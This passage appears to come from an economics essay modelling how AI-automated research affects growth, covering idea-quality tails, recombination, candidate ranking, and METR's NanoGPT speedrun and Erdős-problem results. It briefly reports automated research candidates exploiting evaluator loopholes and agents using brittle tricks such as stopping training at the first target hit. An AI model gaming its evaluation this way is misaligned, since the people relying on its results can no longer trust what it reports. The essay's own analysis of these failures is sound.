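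Jones replies that a cook can reject most recipes without tasting them, such as "chicken ice cream", an example he credits to the economist George Akerlof. Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching billions of positions as a computer does. He also calculates that the number of record-breaking recipes per researcher can stay constant, so no researcher has to evaluate a growing number of good ideas. But researchers still have to find those recipes among a trillion candidates. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombination, by contrast, the capacity to process combinations is the limit on growth.

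### Evidence on the tail

Patent counts offer one way to test Kortum's model against Jones's. Records are large in Kortum's model, so a constant number of patents a year keeps growth steady, whereas records are small in Jones's model, so steady growth needs a rising number of patents. The counts Kortum had to explain were flat, with US inventors receiving about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones points out that in Kortum's model such a rise would have increased economic growth eightfold.

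Changes in patent law could account for some of the rise, but Jones also finds that patents increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over a century, though they were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Kortum left out foreign patents and acknowledged that including them would produce an upward trend. Jones includes them because a country can use ideas from anywhere. That seems right, although a consistent test would then count foreign research too. Fort and colleagues linked a firm's productivity growth to growth in its patents, which also fits Jones's small ideas better.

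Data on what inventions earn point towards thicker tails. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight invention data sets and found that the top 10 per cent of inventions took between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns, whereas they would take 33 per cent under an exponential distribution. A Pareto distribution would need an exponent between about 1 and 1.5 to match those shares.

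Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the distribution. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked the owners of German patents what their patents were worth, and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the answers better than a Pareto. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used methods designed for extreme values and argued for fat tails, with an exponent of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for patent citations. Samples of patents can hardly settle this, because a lognormal distribution can be wide enough that its best draw improves tenfold between one million and 100 million draws, just as the Pareto's does. The two differ over the next hundredfold increase in draws, when the lognormal's best draw improves 7.5 times and the Pareto's improves ten times again.

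Neither citations nor returns measure the technology level, so these exponents cannot be read directly as values of β. If they could, citations would give 3 to 5, close to the figure for the whole economy, and returns would give 1 or less. An invention's earnings depend on the size of its market as well as on the technical advance, so the tail of earnings is probably thicker than the tail of the ideas.

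If ideas have tails as thick as the earnings data suggest, researchers must have evaluated far fewer than all the possible combinations, because otherwise growth would have exploded. If the tail is thin, the best technique would be ahead of the second best by a smaller and smaller percentage, so leading firms' profit margins should dwindle and productivity differences between firms should fade. Jones accepts that his model then needs some other explanation for why both persist.

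### When machines make the draws

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses Jones's mathematics to suggest that AI might make the number of draws grow faster than exponentially. Going from a million draws to a billion would make the best idea 32 times better under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, and 1.5 times better under an exponential tail. Both figures assume that machines draw independently, from the same pool as before, and that someone can evaluate what they draw.

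Copies of one language model do not draw independently. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a model write 4,000 short research ideas on each topic, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its text closely resembled an earlier one. Only 200 were distinct. If 4,000 draws are equivalent to 200 independent ones, the raw count overstates the value of the best idea by a factor of 4.5 under the Pareto tail, and gives 8.3 instead of 5.3 under the exponential. New batches also contained ever fewer new ideas until the total levelled off. This is worse than a constant duplication parameter λ below one would imply, because more effort would then always add something.

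Those were older models, but newer agents show the same pattern. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes more than 20 attempts by AI agents at one machine-learning problem, all of which combined the same two known techniques under different names. Using several models broadens the ideas only a little. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas score 0.554 on a measure of breadth, ideas from different language models score 0.570 against one another, and human papers from the same research areas score 0.599. Models also repeat concepts when asked to combine them. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that when Claude was asked for novel combinations of three research concepts, it included sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks, in 43 per cent of them. A model that reuses one concept this often explores much less of the space of possible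 combinations than Jones's arithmetic assumes.

Models' tendency to propose similar ideas can be reduced, however. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), one model given the backgrounds of 24 different researchers proposed directions that fell into 22 distinct groups. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's coverage of research approaches from 0.74 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of one model started from the same point but stopped improving at very different scores, so starting a new run can be more useful than continuing an old one. Human researchers' draws aren't independent either, because they read the same papers and follow the same trends.

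Repetition also makes it hard to infer the shape of the tail from machine research. In the ten automated research runs that *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) analyses, the best score reached about 80 per cent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. A Pareto tail with exponent 2 would give 50 per cent. A thinner tail could explain the difference, but so could later draws that repeat earlier ones, since the agents were settling on a single training method.

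The assumption that the pool never changes could be wrong in a way that speeds up automated research. Jones defends it for technology as a whole, arguing that the pool contains every possible technology and that the order of discovery arises because some technologies are ingredients for others, as semiconductors were for smartphones. But an individual researcher draws only from the ideas they can think of, and a better AI model may think of better ones. If a new model's ideas are on average twice as valuable as its predecessor's, with the same shape of tail, it needs fewer draws to match the old model's best idea. Under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, it needs a quarter as many. Under an exponential tail, it needs only the square root of the old number, so 10,000 draws match 100 million. If the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail, then, improving the researchers helps far more than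 adding copies of the existing ones.

If the pool keeps improving as technology advances, β itself changes. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, works out the extreme case, in which the value of the worst possible draw rises in proportion to the best technique in use. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, as in Romer's equation. If the pool improves more slowly, so that a one per cent rise in *A* raises the value of all draws by *s* per cent, the same calculation gives

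$$\beta = \alpha (1 - s)$$

With α = 3.4 and *s* = 0.5, β falls to 1.7. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) allows past research to improve the pool but limits the strength of this effect, because the model could not explain the fall in patents per researcher if the effect were too strong. That limit comes from human research and need not hold for a sequence of AI models.

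Training a model to produce better ideas on average doesn't guarantee that its best ideas improve. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes running a model's ideas as experiments and rewarding the model for good results. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model had converged on simple ideas that reliably worked. Such training doesn't help when only results that beat the previous best count. However, an evolutionary search over ideas, guided by the same experiments, beat the baseline solutions by a wide margin.

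The assumption that evaluation takes few resources varies more across fields than the other two. A computer can run and time new software in minutes, so software research can use many draws. Even there, *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), on automated research into computer systems, lists candidates that exploit loopholes in the evaluator among its failures. More draws make this problem worse. If one candidate in a million earns a false top score through a flaw, a search of a thousand candidates will almost certainly miss it, but in a search of ten million, such a candidate will almost certainly be found and selected.

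In drug research or plant breeding, a draw counts only after a clinical trial or a growing season. A machine that proposes a thousand molecules for every place in a trial therefore doesn't raise *N*, the number of draws. It can speed up discovery only if it is good at choosing which molecule to put in the trial.

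## Recombining ideas and ranking the candidates

Trial places and growing seasons limit how many candidates researchers can process, however many they can think of. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argued that the capacity to process candidates eventually limits discovery as a whole. In his model, researchers make new ideas by pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties, and each successful idea can then be paired with all the others.

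### More pairs than anyone can test

A stock of *A* ideas contains *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and supposes that 1 per cent of pairs are useful. Testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now in stock make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those brings the stock to 210. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then accelerates sharply, with 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

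If testing a pair costs $1 million, the whole output of the US economy in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests, which is enough for the fifth round but not the sixth. From then on, the number of available pairs hardly matters, and the rate of discovery depends on how much people spend on testing.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in continuous time. Researchers spread a budget *R* over *H* new pairs, and the chance π that a pair becomes a useful idea rises with the spending on it, *R*/*H*, with diminishing returns:

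$$\dot{A} = H \, \pi(R/H)$$

As pairs multiply, spending per pair shrinks towards zero, where the curve π is almost a straight line. *H* then cancels out, which leaves

$$\dot{A} = \delta R$$

Here δ is the slope of π at zero, which is the number of useful ideas per dollar when money is spread very thinly. This is the idea production function with λ and β both equal to one, except that *A* counts ideas instead of measuring what they achieve.

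Growth would slow down if the research budget were fixed. In Weitzman's model, research uses up goods instead of people's time, so a country that spends a fixed share of its output on research has a budget that grows with its technology. This produces steady exponential growth even without population growth. Tsur and Zemel also show that an economy with plenty of untested pairs of ideas can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital to make research worth paying for.

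### What cheaper processing would change

If AI cut the cost of a test from $1 million to $1,000, it would postpone the limit by only one round. The US economy could then afford up to 21 billion tests a year, easily enough for the sixth round. But that round would produce about 1.5 million new ideas, which would make more than a trillion pairs, far more than the economy could afford to test in a year.

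Cheaper processing matters much more after the limit is reached, because each dollar then buys more discoveries. In Weitzman's long-run solution, with fixed shares of output going to research and to capital, doubling δ permanently raises the growth rate. If capital earns a third of national income, growth rises by a factor of 1.6, for example from 2 to 3.2 per cent a year. Growth less than doubles because the economy must also build more capital to use the new ideas.

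The gain from AI depends largely on which part of the processing gets cheaper. If a test costs $1 million and thinking up the pair accounts for $50,000 of that, an AI that does the thinking for free saves only 5 per cent. An AI that raises the share of useful pairs among those tested from 1 to 5 per cent gives five times as many discoveries for the same money. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also points out that Weitzman makes a strong assumption in keeping the share of useful ideas constant. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth in the model can stop, and if they get easier to combine, it can become infinite.

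### When the scarce resource is the ability to search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, assume that researchers are limited by their ability to search, whatever their budget. A researcher can access only *A* to the power φ of the *A* existing ideas, with φ between zero and one. At φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. The accessible share therefore falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent as knowledge grows, which is another instance of the burden of knowledge.

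Researchers in this model can combine any number of ideas at once. A hundred accessible ideas make 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 31 digits. How many discoveries a researcher makes, up to a constant, depends on a search parameter θ (theta):

$$\frac{2^{\theta A^{\phi}} - 1}{\theta}$$

As θ approaches zero, this becomes 0.69 times the number of accessible ideas. That is roughly how many combinations a researcher could reach by changing one element at a time in a known combination, since 100 ideas allow 100 such changes. With a higher θ, the researcher can search more of the space.

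| Accessible ideas | Discoveries at θ = 0 | Discoveries at θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 620 |
| 200 | 139 | 20,460 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 22.5 quadrillion |

Agrawal and colleagues treat deep learning as a rise in θ, but they assume that complexity eventually overwhelms any search technology, so θ falls back to zero as knowledge grows. The equation then returns to the standard form, with β = 1 − φ. AI leaves technology permanently above its old path, but the growth rate returns to its old value.

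The temporary gain is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Agrawal and colleagues adopt it because any fixed θ above zero eventually makes the growth rate rise without bound. The last row of the table suggests they are right that θ can't stay fixed, because no researcher will make quadrillions of discoveries. But the model doesn't specify how quickly θ falls, so the temporary gain could last ten years or a hundred. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* supports their assumption by noting that 266 ideas have as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. That makes it impossible to check every combination, but a good predictor wouldn't have to check them all.

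Tools that help researchers find existing knowledge instead raise φ and so lower β. If λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. An AI that could use all existing knowledge would have φ = 1 and β = 0, which is Romer's equation. In this model, a better literature search does more for long-run growth than a machine that finds new combinations. That result is a little odd, and it arises only because the model assumes that the effect of improving φ lasts while the effect of improving θ fades.

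In the same paper's model, the benefit of teamwork depends on θ and on how much the researchers' knowledge overlaps. At θ = 0.05, two researchers who each know a different 100 ideas make a total of 1,240 discoveries working separately and 20,460 working together. At θ = 0, they make 139 either way. If their knowledge overlaps completely, the team counts as one person in the model, so a team of identical AI copies would gain nothing from pooling its knowledge.

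### Ranking candidates for costly tests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model a single search, such as the search for a molecule that binds to a particular protein. A prediction model estimates each candidate's chance of success, and researchers test the most promising candidates first. The ranking gives a hazard function, which is the chance that the next test succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. They use this function, the cost of a test and the value of a success to calculate how long researchers should keep searching.

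Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates would work. If *K* successes are scattered at random among *N* candidates, finding the first takes (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1) tests on average, or 91 here. If a model picks out 100 candidates that include 5 of the 10 successes, testing those in random order takes an average of about 17 tests to find the first success. After all 100 have been tested, 5 successes remain among the other 900 candidates, and finding the next one takes about 150 more tests on average.

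| Successes found | Average tests, random order | Average tests, ranked list first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 17 |
| 5 | 455 | 84 |
| 6 | 546 | 250 |
| 10 | 910 | 851 |

The ranking saves more than 80 per cent of the tests for the first five successes but only 6 per cent for all ten. A field that adopts such a model will see a burst of discoveries, and anyone who projects the early pace forward will overestimate later progress unless the model improves as results come in. If researchers retrain it on the first 100 tests and the new list contains the other five successes, finding the sixth success takes about 17 further tests.

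Better prediction can raise the success rate of tests to at most 100 per cent. If one candidate in a hundred works, it can multiply successes per test by up to a hundred, and if one in a million works, in principle by up to a million. The potential gain is therefore largest where successes are rarest. In the idea production function, a better ranking raises δ. When β is above zero, this speeds up growth only temporarily, as a one-off increase in research effort does.

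The effect of better prediction on the amount of testing depends on what a success is worth. *Superhuman science* (2022), an earlier paper by the same economists, finds that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. Suppose each test in the example costs $10,000 and each success is worth $500,000. Testing all 1,000 candidates would cost $10 million and return $5 million, so without a model nobody would test any. Testing only the 100 candidates on the ranked list would cost $1 million and return $2.5 million, so the number of tests rises from zero to 100.

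If each success is worth $1.5 million, the result is reversed, and using the model halves the number of discoveries. Without the model, a company would test all 1,000 candidates for a profit of $5 million. With it, the company makes $6.5 million from the 100 candidates on the list and then stops, because testing the other 900 would cost $9 million and return only $7.5 million.

The company might spend the money it saved on other searches. If it had ten equally good sets of 1,000 candidates, it could test the top 100 in each and find 50 successes with the same 1,000 tests that used to yield 10. How much ranking speeds up discovery therefore depends on the supply of new problems with good candidates. Weitzman's arithmetic suggests that untested combinations are plentiful, but each new set may contain fewer successes than the last.

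### When a ranking can be trusted

In *AI in Science*, a chapter extending their earlier models, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) credit Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, with three requirements for a problem that AI can help solve. The set of possible designs must be too large to search exhaustively, the goal must be clear enough to train a model on, and there must be enough data, real or simulated. Hassabis also claims that many problems nobody can solve by other means meet all three requirements.

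A large dataset isn't enough if it comes from a different kind of candidate. Suppose the model in the example learned from one family of molecules and researchers apply it to another, where its top 100 contain no successes. They waste 100 tests on the list and then need 82 more on average, for a total of 182, twice as many as with no model. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a few candidates from outside the list. Moving 10 of the 100 tests to unranked candidates loses about half a success on average when the model is good, and provides data on parts of the space where it may be wrong.

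The model also needs to rank candidates by what researchers want. A drug must be safe as well as bind to its target. If only one in ten of the molecules that bind is safe, then on average no more than one in ten candidates on a list ranked by binding alone will be usable. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep choosing between such goals. A model might show which candidates offer the best available combinations of binding strength and safety, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

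The tests must also be affordable. At $10,000 a test, the ranked list in the example is worth testing if a success brings in more than $200,000. If each test were a clinical trial costing $10 million, a success would have to bring in more than $200 million. A company with money for only ten trials would have nearly a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing, even though its model is five times better than chance.

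### Why the gains differ between sciences

*AI in Science* divides research into forming a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. In drug discovery, these stages might be noticing that no drug exists for a faulty protein, choosing a class of molecules, picking particular molecules, and measuring whether they bind. The chapter multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in any one raises output per scientist tenfold.

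The benefit of prediction is clearest at the design stage. If exactly one molecule in a million works, random testing takes about half a million tests on average, while a generative model that proposes the right molecule once in every thousand attempts needs about a thousand. In the chapter's model, however, a team can produce at most one question and one idea per period, so better designs let a smaller team make the same discoveries. The total number of discoveries rises only if the scientists who are no longer needed find questions and ideas of their own.

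Agrawal and colleagues expect biology to gain the most because it has large data sets and enormous numbers of possible designs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the standard example. In materials science, AI can propose compounds quickly, but making and measuring them is slow and expensive. Machine-learning research has a short cycle because a computer can run thousands of experiments a day. They expect the smallest gains in theoretical physics, where a new law may have to come from an analogy and there is little data to learn from.

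Scientists may also move to the wrong stage. The chapter uses a geometric mean to measure how evenly a field covers its tasks, and this mean falls sharply when any task is short of people. If 100 scientists are spread equally over four tasks, the geometric mean is 25. If AI makes design so attractive that 70 of them work on it, leaving 10 on each of the other tasks, the mean falls to about 16. In the chapter's materials example, physical synthesis is left short of scientists and holds back the whole field.

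The chapter is less convincing when it assumes that human judgment will remain essential for at least part of the process over roughly the next ten years, particularly for guessing an explanation from a few observations. Its example is ARC, a set of visual puzzles solved by inferring a rule from two or three cases. AI models' scores rose from about 9 per cent on the first version in early 2024 to 87.5 per cent by the end of that year, and from low single digits to 54 per cent on the second version by January 2026. When the third version came out in March 2026, the best AI scored below 1 per cent. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation was reporting a score of 62.7 per cent on its standard test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Solving puzzles isn't the same as doing science, but if these puzzles are the evidence for a lasting human advantage, that evidence has weakened quickly.

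### What has happened in laboratories

The ranking models predict that a laboratory that follows an AI ranking should find more successes per test than one that doesn't, with the largest advantage at the start. Experimenters could test this directly, but good evidence is scarce. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries at a large materials laboratory. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the study is not evidence for or against the prediction.

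Several of the remaining results concern predictions. Agrawal and colleagues describe GNoME, a system that predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystals and picked out 380,000 as stable. This shows that AI can shorten a very long list of candidates, but not how many of the 380,000 are useful. A laboratory that made and tested one a day would need more than a thousand years to get through them all.

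In the chapter's other materials example, researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a model that screens metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Specialists who examined the model's candidates said they had problems binding the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A member of the team replied that they had set out to try new techniques, not to identify materials conclusively. In medicine, researchers at McMaster University and MIT used AI to screen a large set of compounds and found abaucin, which acts against a dangerous species of bacteria. Abaucin is a real find, but we can't tell from a single success how many tests the ranking saved.

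Larger studies count papers or people instead of successful tests. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2024 and found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who took up language models posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints, depending on the repository. Some of that increase probably comes from faster writing rather than from choosing better candidates.

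The evidence on AlphaFold is closer to the ranking models. Cavalli (2024), also cited in *AI in Science*, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold was introduced, to check and interpret its predictions. This fits the case in which a ranking makes new tests worth paying for, although AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape and doesn't rank drugs. Kim (2025) found that tools like AlphaFold speed up progress where data are plentiful but may not lead researchers to areas with sparse data unless people deliberately direct the search there.

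## Ideas that machines can reach and ideas they cannot

Kim's result suggests that an AI tool can be very fast on some problems and of little help on others. Most growth models ignore this difference because they count human and machine research in the same units. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) build on it in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which treats the possible improvements to a technology as apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple, while AI agents, which work on tasks by themselves, pick quickly but reach only the lower branches.

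### Why one number is not enough

The agent's reach, *m*, is the share of possible improvements that it is able to find at all. Let *x*ᴴ and *x*ᴬ be the money spent so far on people and on agents, and let *q*ᴴ and *q*ᴬ be the rates at which each unit of money finds improvements. The share that nobody has found yet is

$$\text{unfound} = m \, e^{-q_H x_H - q_A x_A} + (1-m) \, e^{-q_H x_H}$$

The first term covers improvements within the agent's reach, which people and agents both look for. The second covers those that only people can find. Because the search is random, each extra unit of spending finds the same fraction of what is left, so both terms shrink exponentially. If *q*ᴴ is 1, one unit spent on people leaves 37 per cent of the improvements unfound, and two units leave 14 per cent.

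Suppose there are 100 improvements, agents can reach 60 of them, and agents are ten times as productive per dollar as people. The first money should go to agents. They are worth paying for until the improvements within their reach make up only a tenth of everything unfound, because at that point their tenfold speed no longer compensates for the smaller pool. This happens when 4.4 of the 60 are left, since 4.4 is a tenth of 44.4. The general formula for how much to spend on agents is

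$$x_A = \frac{1}{q_A} \ln\left(\frac{m(q_A - q_H)}{(1-m)\,q_H}\right)$$

which here gives 0.26 units. At that point 44 per cent of the improvements are unfound, compared with 77 per cent if the same money had gone to people. Spending another 0.26 units on agents would find only 4 more improvements, while people would find 10 for the same money.

Now suppose that people had found the same number of improvements without any agents. They would have picked from the whole tree, leaving about 27 improvements within an agent's reach and 18 beyond it. In the first tree, only 4 were left within reach. If all improvements are equally valuable, the technology level *A* is the same in both cases, so *A* alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will add. Cunningham and Shetty therefore track two numbers, the improvements left within reach and those left beyond it.

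### A one-time gain

After the agents finish, people resume work at their old proportional rate, finding 63 per cent of the remaining ideas with each unit of spending. The table compares this with a standard model in which AI doubles every human researcher's productivity.

| Total spending | Unfound, people only | Unfound, agents first, then people | Unfound, people twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
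| 0.26 | 77% | 44% | 59% |
| 1 | 37% | 21% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 0.2% |

People working alone would have needed 0.81 units to get down to 44 per cent, so the agents save 0.55 units, and that saving never grows. In standard models, by contrast, AI either speeds up human researchers or adds machine researchers that can do the same work, and the benefit continues for as long as the research does.

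Cunningham and Shetty also translate their model into the standard equation by making *A* proportional to the *r*th power of the logarithm of 1/unfound. People working alone then have a constant return to research. If *r* is 1, agents put technology 55 per cent ahead of the human-only path after one unit of spending, but only 5.5 per cent ahead after ten. Doubling human researchers' productivity would instead keep technology at twice the human-only level throughout.

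Greater reach saves more than greater speed. In the example, doubling the agents' speed would raise the saving from 0.55 to 0.70 units, and even infinitely fast agents could save no more than 0.92 units. Raising their reach from 0.6 to 0.8 at the original speed would increase the saving to 1.15 units.

Each new generation of models should therefore bring a jump in progress, followed by a return to human research. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress may still look smooth because new models come out so often. They also expect models' reach to vary within AI research. Agents can cheaply try thousands of ways of prompting a model, but testing a change to how a large model is trained takes a long and expensive experiment.

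### When agents extend their own reach

In AI research, the improvements that agents find can go into the next model and extend its reach. Cunningham and Shetty rank improvements by difficulty and assume that each model finds everything up to its limit before its successor arrives. Once the total number of finds has passed a minimum, every further find, by a person or an agent, raises the next model's limit by a fixed amount *b*. If *f* is the density of improvements at the current limit, progress continues without human help when

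$$f \, b > 1$$

Suppose a new model's limit is 2 points higher on the difficulty scale than the previous model's, and each improvement the agents find raises the next model's limit by half a point. If those 2 points contain six improvements, the next limit rises by 3 points, and the one after that by 4.5 if improvements stay as dense. If they contain only two, the next limit rises by 1 point and the one after that by half a point. The increases keep halving at that density, so the agents stall 2 points above the new model's limit.

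This is a local version of the general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that each round of improvement must make the next one larger. It depends on the improvements just above the current limit, so agents could stall where these are sparse, even if there are many more higher up. People can help them past such a gap, because human discoveries also improve the next model. But people also use up improvements that the agents would have found. If people have already found half of those just above the limit, *f* times *b* must exceed 2. Cunningham and Shetty's condition omits this adjustment. They describe this part of the model as a proof of concept and don't estimate *f* or *b*.

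### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. The deepest idea was Muon, a new method of updating a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. The official history credits four records to AI agents working with people. All four used shallow or moderate ideas, such as raising the minimum learning rate, which is consistent with agents finding mainly the easier ideas. But METR adds that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times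 faster, and the deeper ones contributed the remaining factor of 1.5.

In a later study, published in July, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun and introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and people are better value above it. In the worked example the horizon is 0.92 units, and at that budget either would leave 40 per cent unfound. Tripling the agents' speed would barely change the horizon, so it mainly measures their reach.

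METR estimated the cost of human work by interviewing two leading contributors about six records, which had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. The two sources together gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

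That effort stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which would put idea difficulty β near zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The hours are also uncertain, because the language model's estimates for individual records only weakly matched what contributors reported. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent on background thinking and conversation. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average from the interviews.

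METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. Their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300, equivalent to 15 and 22 hours of human work, whereas Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated in April that agents could contribute between a week and a month. People had put in about $250,000 worth of work in total.

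The competition's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth keeping. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" but praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. Other changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could make a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The ranking of the two best models nearly holds under these changes, but no single dollar figure is very reliable. METR tested agents only on their own, and people using agents might do better than people or agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study did not include newer models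 such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Agents in these runs slowed down, as the model predicts, but they may not have reached a fixed limit. In the worked example, agents find 56 improvements with the first 0.26 units of spending, 4 more when spending doubles, and less than one more when it doubles again. METR's newer agents instead kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. That looks more like improvements getting steadily harder for agents than like such a limit, in which case what agents can reach depends partly on the budget.

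In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a larger gain from a run he called autoresearch. Cunningham and Shetty report that over about two days an agent tried some 700 changes to the training of a small language model and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them by hand. Under the apple-picking model, one possible explanation for the gap between 11 per cent and METR's 1 to 1.5 is that the speedrun's 38 contributors, some of them using agents, had already taken many of the easy improvements. But the tasks, agents and budgets differed, so this comparison can't show whether that explanation is right.

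A better test would start the same agent from several points in the speedrun's history. The model predicts that an agent starting from older code will gain more but end with slower training than today's record. METR tried starting from a record set in November 2024, but the AI models' training data included some of the later improvements. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed to apply "known speedrun improvements".

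### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A model is less likely to remember the answer when a mathematical problem is still open, and a computer can check the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom (a mathematician, not the economist who studied research productivity) chose the problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

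Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try most of the problems again, often with a larger budget. Counting every attempt, it solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four. It solved three more in some attempts but not others. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

These results are strong evidence that reach varies from problem to problem. The model succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had had that chance of success, the probability of six successes in six attempts on one problem would have been less than one in a million.

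Some of the 56 problems may only need more tries, though, since a problem that the model could solve one time in five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. But retrying had low returns. The original run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five.

Requiring a computer-checked proof may also understate what models can reach. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, the language the test requires. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could therefore find an argument but run out of money before it finished writing the Lean version.

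By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an unreleased internal model. At least five of the newly solved problems must be among the 56 that GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, because only seven others had remained unsolved.

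Cunningham and Shetty expect this pattern when a new model reaches higher branches. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to jumping machines that clear the lowest walls in a mountain range and might clear a few more after the next big advance. The pattern isn't clean evidence that reach alone increased, because OpenAI did not work under Epoch's limits. OpenAI says the average result in its release took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, but that average covers far more than the Erdős problems.

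The range of problems that AI can solve has changed quickly, so an estimate of *m* from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Not all of the solutions are shallow. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao credits a proof with revealing an undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes.

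### Where the simplifications matter

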